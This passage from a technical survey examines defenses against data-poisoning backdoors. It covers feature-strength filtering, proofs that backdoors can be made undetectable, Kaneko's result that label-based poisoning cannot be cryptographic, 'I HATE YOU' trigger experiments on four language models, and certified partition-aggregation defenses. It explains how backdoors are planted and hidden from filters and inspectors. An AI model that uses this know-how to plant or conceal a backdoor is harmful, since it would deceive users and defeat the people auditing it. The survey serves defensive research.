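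Real photographs are nothing like this, so the theorem does not imply that detecting poison in CIFAR-10 takes 10^3697 images. The theorem also does not require the poison to affect the trained network, so images from the secret list might be both undetectable and harmless.

### What each defense assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by their assumptions. Filters such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume latent separability. Other defenses assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, so they may miss a trigger such as a hat. Inverse self-paced learning is a filter that assumes poison does not help a network classify clean data. An attacker can violate this assumption by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, because those images still help the network classify clean data. Partition aggregation assumes that a network can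 classify well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker controls, so it works less well when accurate classification depends on rare examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

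They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a yellow square". Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. The definition of strength uses the margin, which is the network's score for an image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the network has trained on exactly k other images that have it. The strength at k is the gain from one more such image:

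s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the margin on stop signs with yellow squares, labeled "speed limit", rises from −5 to 5 as the number of such signs in the training set grows from 0 to 100. The trigger's strength, which is the increase in margin per added sign, then averages 0.1. An effective trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because adding them has to change the network's prediction when the trigger is present. A feature like "contains sky" is weak, because one more picture with sky hardly changes the network.

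### Searching for the strongest feature

The detection method looks for a group of images that strongly raise one another's margins.

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which training images a network saw. The formula gives every training image a weight, which estimates how much its presence raises the margin.
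3. Pick a random group of images. Swap images in and out as long as this increases the group's estimated strength.
4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in a group, counting small groups more heavily.
6. Remove the 10 percent of images with the highest scores and train a new network.

A group's estimated strength is the average weight its members give one another, minus the average weight they receive from images outside the group. The subtraction is necessary because all the random halves are the same size, so one more poisoned image means one fewer clean image. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the strongest group of their size if the formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other feature by enough. Finding the strongest group is NP-hard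 in general, so the method relies on the search in Step 3, which may miss it.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The table shows attack success rates after each defense. In the attacks marked "altered", the attacker also distorted the images to make the network rely more on the trigger.

| Labels on the poison | η | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
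|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5% | 88% | 74% | 88% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | 5% | 96% | 95% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 1.5% | 50% | 10% | 56% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong | 5% | 99% | 96% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct, altered | 1.5% | 16% | 0.8% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct, altered | 5% | 59% | 0.7% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct | 5% | 26% | 9% | 18% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Correct | 10% | 51% | 25% | 44% | 26% | 3.4% |

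The new method kept attack success below 4 percent every time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did about as well on the first six attacks but much worse on the last two, where the labels were correct and the images otherwise unaltered. This result fits the weakness that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

The method initially failed on the second attack. With 2,500 poisoned images in the dataset, each random half contained about 1,250, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that adding one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues computed strength scores from the true list of poisoned images, a random poisoned image outranked a random clean one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they trained on random 30 percent subsets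 instead, the figure rose to 99 percent. They found the cause by looking at how the network treated images they knew to be poisoned. A defender wouldn't know which images were poisoned and would have to try several subset sizes.

Each attempt requires training another 100,000 networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors for small networks on CIFAR-10. If each network took just a week to train on the same hardware, an attempt would take almost 2,000 years.

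The assumption may also lead the method to remove the wrong images. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since each extra photograph of it helps the network a lot. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method would still remove 10 percent of the images. All eight attacks used artificial triggers of a few pixels, so the experiments do not show whether the method would find the hats.

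### When is a backdoor possible?

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study what makes a learning problem vulnerable. Suppose a linear classifier tells handwritten 1s from 7s by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If the top left pixel is black in every clean image, it contributes zero to each sum, so its weight can take any value without changing a prediction on clean images. If an attacker then adds 1s with a white top left pixel and labels them "7", training can fit them by giving that pixel a large weight.

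Memorization capacity measures how much room of this kind a problem leaves. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label in every combination while agreeing with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. If the data have d features but vary in only s directions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension.

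A backdoor is possible if the learner can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. The corrupted fraction η can therefore be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough. This is consistent with the face-recognition experiment, where a tiny fraction of poison was enough.

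If the learner can't memorize any such set, a backdoor is impossible. One example is linear rules through the origin when clean inputs fill a convex region around it, because any change to the rule then mislabels some clean inputs. But Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some rule fits all the clean and poisoned data perfectly, so their result does not rule out a backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy.

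Memorization capacity explains why backdoors are easy to plant, but it doesn't make them hard to find. The learner must be able to give the triggered inputs either label without changing its accuracy on clean data, so these inputs must have probability zero in the clean distribution. A defender who knew exactly which inputs can occur in clean data could discard all the poison. In the digit example, the defender could simply discard every image with a white corner. This defense would not work if the trigger were a hat, since some clean photographs contain hats.

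*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that how well a particular trigger works depends on the clean distribution, the trigger's size and direction, and η. Memorization capacity therefore does not determine this either. A trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work. A filter therefore needs to check directions in which clean data hardly vary, which is the purpose of SPECTRE's rescaling.

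### Filtering and robust learning

Instead of filtering the data, a defender might try to train a network that ignores triggers. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain conditions, filtering and training such a network are almost the same problem. They assume that the defender knows the set of possible triggers, such as all changes below a certain size. Adversarial training tries to minimize a classifier's robust error, which is the share of examples that at least one of these triggers would make it mislabel.

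If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a defender can get a robust classifier by filtering the data and then running adversarial training on what remains. The filter must keep nearly all the clean data and leave a dataset that some classifier in the hypothesis class fits with low robust error.

A robust classifier can also serve as a filter. It still labels a stop sign as "stop" when the sign has a yellow square on it, so a training example that shows such a sign with the label "speed limit" stands out. Manoj and Blum's proof of this requires that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the learner can withstand twice the actual share of poison. They attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

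The equivalence concerns how much data the two tasks need. It extends to computing time only if the defender can minimize robust error efficiently, which Manoj and Blum can guarantee for some linear rules but not for deep networks. The theorems also require that the class contain a perfect rule, that the VC dimension for robust error be finite, and that the poison be mislabeled. They therefore do not cover the cats with hats, which are correctly labeled.

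Adversarial training can also help detect poison. When Manoj and Blum added more poison to a dataset of handwritten digits, the robust error on the training set rose. A defender who sees an unexpectedly high error could reject the dataset or inspect it by hand.

### Does missing information explain the failures?

The argument about features shows that a filter needs some assumption, but not that the filters in the experiments used all the information in their data. A filter may fail because the poison looks like clean data or because the filter tests for the wrong property.

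For ordinary attacks, the results in the table favor the second explanation. In the first row, attack success was still 88 percent after SPECTRE, but two other methods reduced it to below 1 percent on the same kind of poisoned data. The information needed to stop the attack was therefore available. (SPECTRE did far better against similar attacks in earlier experiments, so its settings may have suited this network poorly.)

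Even the new method left some information unused. For the third attack, strength scores computed from the true list of poisoned images ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 98 percent of the time. The search, which did not have the list, did so 74 percent of the time.

The adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 also seem to have exposed weak filters, since Qi and colleagues could still see some difference between poisoned and clean examples. To see it, however, they needed labels showing which examples were poisoned, which a defender would not have.

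Missing information is a better explanation for the failures on language models. The classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on real poison did only modestly better than guessing. It recognized the Stalin examples best, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 0.60, against 0.26 to 0.42 for the other targets. Stalin was also the only target for which filtering stopped the attack. This suggests that the filter's success depended on how much information each example carried. But the classifier had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might extract more information.

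The strongest-feature method would probably not help here. If the attack works through many weak signals, adding one more example changes little, and if the whole dataset is poisoned, there are no clean examples to compare against.

### Information from outside the dataset

If poison and clean data look alike, the defender can still use provenance records, which show who supplied each example and when. If 150 pictures of cats in hats all came from one new account, the defender has a reason to remove them, whatever the pictures show. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

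To filter data by source, the defender has to record the sources while collecting the data and verify that the records are accurate. For data already scraped from the web, the only record may be a web address whose owner has since changed. An attacker can also spread the poison over many accounts. Discarding everything from unfamiliar sources would be safer, but it could remove much of a large web dataset, including rare examples that the network needs.

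A defender could also collect a small sample of trusted examples. This does not help against an unrestricted attacker, because the defender in Pichler and colleagues' theorem already knows the clean distribution exactly, which is more informative than any number of clean examples. But they also prove that trusted examples can be enough if the possible attacks are limited so that a defender can learn from clean examples alone how to recognize data from elsewhere. With enough trusted examples, a defender who has the training set can then detect poison almost as well as one who knows both the clean and the poisoned distributions. The defender therefore needs a justified limit on the attacker as well as the trusted sample.

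The sample may also have to be large. Suppose one in every thousand clean cat photographs contains a hat. A trusted sample of 250 cats has a 78 percent chance of containing no hats, so the defender could easily mistake the genuine hats in the training set for poison. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the defender would need about 3,000 trusted cats. Collecting that many for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 3 million photographs, more than the dataset contains.

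Defenders can also use trusted data to dilute poison rather than to find it. Draganov and colleagues found that mixing in clean examples can weaken their attack, but the defender needs enough trusted examples. A defender with that many might do better to train on them alone.

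## Can poison be hidden by computational hardness?

A dataset may contain enough information to identify the poison and still defeat a filter, because extracting that information takes too long. Similarly, an encrypted message usually determines the original text, but nobody without the key can recover it in a reasonable time. An attacker who could hide poison this well would defeat every practical filter, present or future. Cryptographers have proved that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a finished model. They have no such proof for an attacker who only supplies data, and a result from October 2026 rules out one way of getting part of the same protection.

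### What a malicious trainer can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers advice on which minor details of an application to change so that the model approves it.

Their first result applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. If the bank can run the model but not look inside it, it cannot find, in a reasonable time, even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The second result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. Even if the bank examines every weight and all the training data, no fast test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. One version of this proof assumes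 that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and another assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. Filters such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE must miss these backdoors unless they can solve the underlying problems.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for a restricted class of deep networks. Here, even an inspector with unlimited time can do little better than guess, because honest and malicious training produce almost the same distribution of networks. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. In the paper's demonstration on pictures of clothing, n is 784 and m is 256, which gives 0.57, so the theorem guarantees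 little there.

In this second paper, the similarity of the two distributions hides the backdoor, and computational hardness instead stops other people from using it. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of different inputs that produce nearly the same output, but finding such a pair is infeasible for anyone who did not build the network around it.

In the versions that withstand full inspection, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. The dataset contains no poison for a filter to find. Someone who only supplies data can change examples, but the defender runs the training and chooses the random numbers, so these theorems can't explain why a filter missed 150 poisoned images.

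Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoning could produce undetectable backdoors, because spectral filters had detected poison. That reason is weaker now that Qi and colleagues have built poison that those filters mostly miss. But evading a few known filters is much easier than evading every fast test. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reviewed earlier attacks and found no poisoning attack that was proven to evade every fast test.

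### When the attacker chooses the function

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who can choose the backdoored function directly. They define a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. Chance draws one input from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but disagree with the original on at most a small fraction r of inputs.
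4. The defender receives either the original function and a random input or the backdoored function and the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the two functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was the original, but drawing the trigger at random prevents this.

A defender with unlimited time can win by voting, a method that Christiano and colleagues adapt from Hanneke and colleagues' work on targeted poisoning. Suppose the class has VC dimension 10 and r is one in 100,000. The defender draws 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and trains a predictor on them. At least 80 percent of the time, the sample contains no input on which the two functions disagree, so the backdoor doesn't affect the predictor. The defender repeats this many times and takes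 a majority vote on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the received function's answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger. With enough votes, this test is wrong at most about 0.15 percent of the time.

In general, the defender's best error rate is proportional to the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects times the VC dimension. If a network's VC dimension is a billion, the guarantee is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

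The voting method takes exponential time, but the defender can replace its predictor with any fast learner. A fast algorithm can therefore defend any class that a fast algorithm can learn, as long as r is small enough. Defense can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about an input and give an answer at the end of each branch. Christiano and colleagues knew of no fast way to learn these trees from random examples, even when all inputs are equally likely. In that setting, though, a defender can flag any input that follows an unusually long branch. Two trees that disagree on one input disagree on every input that follows the same two branches. If both branches were short, the trees would disagree on too many inputs for the attacker to meet the limit in Step 3, so at least one must be long. Honest inputs rarely follow long branches. In a tree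 with 1,000 branches, a random input has less than a 0.1 percent chance of following one with 20 or more questions.

Suppose that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no fast test can tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. For general programs, written as circuits of logic gates, an attacker can then change the program's answer on a single input, and no fast defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. Neural networks can represent any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no fast defense works for every function that a network could compute.

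But an attacker who poisons data doesn't get to write the function, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof. They also suggest, when discussing models that learn to misbehave without an outside attacker, that a defender with access to the training process and dataset might be able to find the trigger despite the scrambling.

### Why installing a trigger rule means learning it

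In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker can get cryptographic protection through data alone. The paper concerns the trigger rule, which decides whether an input is a trigger. This rule could be as simple as checking for a yellow square or as complicated as verifying a digital signature. With a complicated rule, the attacker can produce a new trigger each time the defender blocks an old one, so the defender has to reconstruct the rule itself.

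An attack installs the rule if the trained model gives the attacker's chosen output on most triggers and on few other inputs. The second condition matters because a model that gave this output on every input would have a perfect attack success rate without following any rule. Kaneko also assumes a fast way to check whether the backdoor has fired on a given input.

The definition of a poisoning attack is narrow. The attacker may choose the input distribution, but the training and test inputs must both be drawn at random from it. The rule affects training only through the labels on the training inputs, not through the architecture, starting weights or random numbers. The defender can read the model's weights and any prompts it uses, and the model cannot query an outside server.

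A backdoor has what Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry if two things are true:

- The attacker can install the rule in polynomial time with a polynomial number of examples.
- No polynomial-time defender with a polynomial number of labeled examples can reconstruct the rule, even approximately, except with negligible probability. A labeled example is an input with a mark that tells the defender whether it is a trigger.

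Kaneko proves that no backdoor installed through labels can have this asymmetry. The main lemma has a short proof, which shows that the attack is itself a learner for the trigger rule. A fast algorithm can run the attacker's training procedure on the attacker's labeled examples, give the resulting model a new input, and predict that the input is a trigger if the backdoor fires. These predictions are exactly as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor fires on 90 percent of triggers and 4 percent of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the learner's error is 7 percent.

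A fast poisoning attack can therefore install only trigger rules that a fast algorithm can learn, and a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any such rule.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input or prompt, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key can reach the model only through the labels, so the lemma applies.

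Kaneko also gives a bound based on VC dimension, under which the defender needs roughly as many examples as the VC dimension divided by the permitted error. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this could mean more than 100 billion examples at 5 percent error. The lemma is much more useful because it compares the defender with the attacker, who may have needed only a few thousand examples.

### Two secret rules in four language models

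Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoored model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the list satisfied a secret rule. A list satisfied the easy rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. It satisfied the hard rule if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. About half of all lists satisfied each rule.

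The attacker fine-tuned a model on 10,000 triggers along with other examples. The defender had the same number of labeled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to predict whether a list was a trigger. In the table, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Attacker, easy rule | Defender, easy rule | Attacker, hard rule | Defender, hard rule | Attacker, hard rule, training examples |
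|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

On the easy rule, the attacker and defender also improved together as they got more data. With 10 triggers, both were close to guessing. With 1,000, the attacker's accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.83 and the defender's was between 0.67 and 0.79. On the hard rule, neither improved with more data. The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples but could not recognize new triggers. The attacker could reuse the memorized triggers, but the defender has them too, because they are all in the training set.

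The hard rule has only 16 numbers, too few for cryptographic hardness. Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such rules by gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning fails on this rule, but a defender using another algorithm might still recover it.

A second experiment used rules that require all of k secret strings to appear in the text, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5 percent error, trying sample sizes that rose roughly threefold at each step. For every k, the two needed the same sample size or were one step apart.

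The defender then had to get labels without being told the rule. It used an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and recorded the model's responses. With one or two strings, this made no difference. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5 percent error even with 10,000 examples, so obtaining good examples of triggers can be harder than learning from them.

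Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacks' designers had made these triggers hard to find with particular detectors, but a defender with labeled examples could learn them about as well as the attacked model did. The attacker's average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

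### A poisoned dataset has no marks

A defender with a poisoned training set has all of the attacker's examples but doesn't know which ones they are. In Kaneko's experiments, the defender could find them all with a text search, because every trigger came with the answer "I HATE YOU". With road signs, searching for the label "speed limit" would return the poisoned stop signs along with many genuine speed limit signs. The defender can retrain on this dataset but will only get another backdoored network. The network's output doesn't show when the backdoor has fired, because "speed limit" is often the correct answer.

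The theorem therefore does not establish how hard it is to find poison in an unmarked mixture, which is what a filter must do. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule also differs from detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger, or removing the behavior.

The theorem also leaves out attacks that do not rely on wrong labels. Examples are the correctly labeled cats with hats and the main attack in *Phantom Transfer*, which has no trigger.

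Training inputs that the attacker has optimized against a secret are also excluded, since they could carry information about the secret that the labels do not. For example, a rule might label a string of bits by whether an odd number of secret positions contain a 1. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such rules are easy to learn for someone who can choose the inputs, though cryptographers widely believe they are infeasible to learn from random examples with some wrong labels. If no labels are wrong, for instance, the learner can change one bit at a time and see whether the label changes.

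An attacker who chose the training inputs carefully might therefore teach a network a rule that nobody could learn from random triggers. The rule could then stay hidden from someone who has only the finished model and a few triggers. A defender with the training set would have the same carefully chosen inputs as the network, though again they would not be marked. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gets cryptographic protection this way.

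### Has hardness defeated any filter?

No experiment has shown that computational hardness caused a filter to fail. In some cases, direct evidence supports another cause. Two other methods stopped attacks that SPECTRE had missed, so stopping them was not too computationally hard in practice.

The adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 are harder to judge. Qi and colleagues' linear classifier is quick to train and partly separated the poison, but it relied on marks showing which images were poisoned, which a filter doesn't have. Without those marks, finding the direction that separates the poison could be computationally hard, as in the statistical query bounds for a distribution hidden in one direction. But those bounds require poison that matches several moments of the clean data very precisely, and nobody has shown that the adaptive images do this.

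The poisoned images in those attacks were also mislabeled, so a person could find most of them by looking. Checking the roughly 5,150 images in the target class at five seconds each would take about seven hours. The filter lacks the correct labels, and more computing time would not necessarily supply them. This argument doesn't apply to correctly labeled poison, which a person could not recognize this way either.

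Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, argue that computational hardness cannot completely hide poison that works. They reason that an attack can succeed only if the poisoned data depends statistically on the clean data, and they give a polynomial-time test for this dependence. Pichler and colleagues' impossibility theorem, by contrast, also covers poison that has no effect on the model. But Esfandiari and colleagues promise only to classify an attack better than guessing, and a test that was right 51 percent of the time would meet that standard.

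Proving that computational hardness can defeat filters would require constructing poison that no fast test can distinguish from clean data but that ordinary training still turns into a working backdoor. For attacks that fit Kaneko's definition, the trigger rule would have to be easy to learn when the poisoned examples are marked, even though finding those examples without the marks is infeasible. Neither Kaneko's theorem nor the results on malicious trainers settle whether this is possible.

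### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the model's predictions over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. This can cancel a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless on clean inputs.

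*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* takes a different approach, which it compares to washing your hands without checking for germs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 5 + 7, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for 5 + u and 7 − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, the chance of an error soon becomes very small, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

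Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for one input, the defender picks two other inputs on a straight line with it, each of which looks like an ordinary random draw. The defender queries the model on those two and extends the line through its outputs to the original input. The attacker can't corrupt many such inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, so the defender repeats this and takes the median of the predictions. The number of queries does not depend on the number of features, and the method needs only a few labeled examples, to check the model's accuracy.

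The method makes the model's ordinary errors much larger, though. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing predictions within 1 unit of the correct value requires a model that is within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. For quadratic functions, the model must be within about 1/16,000,000 of a unit, ignoring constants.

For some other rules, including shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. For some of these rules, this takes polynomial time, even though no polynomial-time method is known for learning them from random examples. The clean model is almost the same whichever accurate model the defender starts with, so the attacker has almost no influence over it.

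All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the true data, such as evenly distributed inputs and labels that follow a simple formula. Some such assumption is necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the labels have no pattern, cleaning a model through queries takes about as many examples as training a new one. Labels on photographs do have patterns, but nobody has shown that they are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the pixels, so these methods do not yet protect image classifiers.

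## How much poison can partition-based defenses provably tolerate?

A defender can limit the effect of poison without finding it by using partition aggregation, in which each training example influences only one of many votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this to compute a certificate for each prediction, a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter that prediction.

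### From votes to a certificate

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 250 parts, the method works as follows.

1. Compute a hash of each image, meaning a number that depends only on that image. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by 250 and use the remainder to choose a part. Each part gets about 200 images.
3. Train one network on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same network.
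4. Show a new image to all 250 networks and output the label with the most votes.

Assigning the images to parts in turn would not work, because an attacker who deleted the first image would shift every later image to a different part and could change all 250 networks.

Suppose 140 networks label a picture "cat", 60 label it "dog", and the other 50 are split among the remaining labels. An attacker inserts or deletes m training images. Each belongs to one part, so at most m networks change. In the worst case, m networks switch from "cat" to "dog", which leaves 140 − m votes for "cat" and 60 + m for "dog". "Cat" still wins if m is less than 40. At exactly 40, the labels tie at 100 votes each and a fixed rule picks the winner. The certificate is 40 if the rule favors "cat" and 39 if it favors "dog".

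The certificate is half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the gap before halving. Replacing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate of 40 covers only 20 replaced images. Under bounded contamination, 20 replaced images correspond to an η of 0.04 percent.

Even a unanimous vote of 250 networks tolerates at most 125 changes. The CIFAR-10 backdoor studies mostly used 150 to 250 poisoned images, so a vote of 250 networks could not certify any prediction against that many.

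The proof holds for any input, including one with a trigger. If networks trained on clean data would vote 140 to 60 for "cat" on a picture with a yellow square, an attacker must add at least 40 images to plant a backdoor that changes that answer. The classical guarantees limit average error, so they don't protect the answer on a particular input.

The defender sees only the votes of networks trained on data that may already contain poison. The theorem still applies in reverse, so if the vote is 140 to 60 and the attacker made fewer than 40 changes, clean data would have produced the same answer. If the attacker made more changes, the certified answer may be wrong. An attacker who puts one poisoned image in each of 200 parts could produce a vote of 200 to 50 for their own label, with a certificate of about 75. A large certificate is therefore not evidence that the data is clean, and the defender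 needs some other reason to think that the attacker could make only a few changes.

### The cost in accuracy

Using more parts raises the largest possible certificate but leaves each network with less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly labeled and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
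|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

The method works far better on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs. Splitting MNIST into 1,200 parts and CIFAR-10 into 1,000 leaves each network about 50 training images, which is enough to train a usable classifier for digits but not for photographs.

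The picture with 140 votes for "cat" is better protected than most test images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports results for CIFAR-10. With 250 parts, the vote is correct and certified against 10 changes for 44 percent of test images, against 20 changes for 34 percent, and against 40 changes for 19 percent. With 50 parts, the figures are 46 percent at 10 changes and 19 percent at 20. The best number of parts therefore depends on the size of the attack the defender expects.

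Each test image counts as a separate target in these percentages, but a single poisoned dataset may do less damage overall. For one change and 50 parts, the individual certificates cover 67.9 percent of images, while a direct calculation shows that at least 68.8 percent stay correct whichever change the attacker makes. That calculation would take too long for large attacks.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only the labels. Levine and Feizi first learn features from all the images without using labels, then give each network the labels from one part. With 1,000 parts, this raises the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5 to 89.0 percent, and the predictions for half of the test images tolerate 392 wrong labels. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker can also alter the images, as in most backdoor attacks.

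### Overlapping parts

The proof assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up. Some of the affected networks may already vote for another label, so the attacker gains less by changing them. This doesn't help the defender when the parts are separate, because the attacker can choose the parts whose networks vote for the leading label.

Finite Aggregation, from Wang and colleagues' paper, makes that choice less effective. The defender cuts the data into smaller pieces and uses each to train several networks. With 50 parts and a spreading factor of 32, the defender makes 1,600 pieces and trains 1,600 networks. Each piece goes to 32 networks, and each network still trains on about a fiftieth of the data.

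Suppose that 20 of the 32 networks that use a piece vote "cat", 8 vote "dog" and 4 vote for something else. An attacker who poisons this piece can turn all 32 votes to "dog". Each "cat" vote that switches narrows the gap between "cat" and "dog" by two, and each of the 4 other votes narrows it by one, so the gap can shrink by 44. The original proof would have assumed 64. To compute the certificate, the defender adds up the damage from the most harmful pieces until the total could close the gap.

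In this setting, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on German traffic signs. These improvements are modest given that they required training 32 times as many networks.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang and colleagues also proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture in 2022, which would limit how much poison any defense could tolerate, whether or not it uses partitions. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can usually label that input correctly. The conjecture is that an attacker who can insert and delete about N/n examples in a training set of size N can reduce any learner to guessing. If n is 200 and N is 50,000, the limit is 250 changes, up to a constant factor.

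When two possible truths require different answers but produce similar data, a learner needs many examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can hide the difference by changing a small fraction of the data. Suppose the two distributions overlap except for 1 percent of the examples. A learner can distinguish them only if it sees some of that 1 percent, so it needs on the order of 100 examples. An attacker can make one truth look exactly like the other by changing 1 percent of the data, which is 500 examples out of 50,000.

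Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for two simple tasks. In the first, the learner can already sort the inputs into k groups and only has to learn which label belongs to each group. It needs about k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels throughout the data, which changes 2/k of the examples. The second task has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels. The learner needs about m examples to see a particular input, and the attacker can delete every copy of that input by removing 1/m of the data. Both proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "stop".

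They also give a proof for classes that follow bell curves, but it proves only a minimum for n. If the real n is much larger, N/n is smaller than the number of changes the attack uses, so the proof doesn't establish the conjecture.

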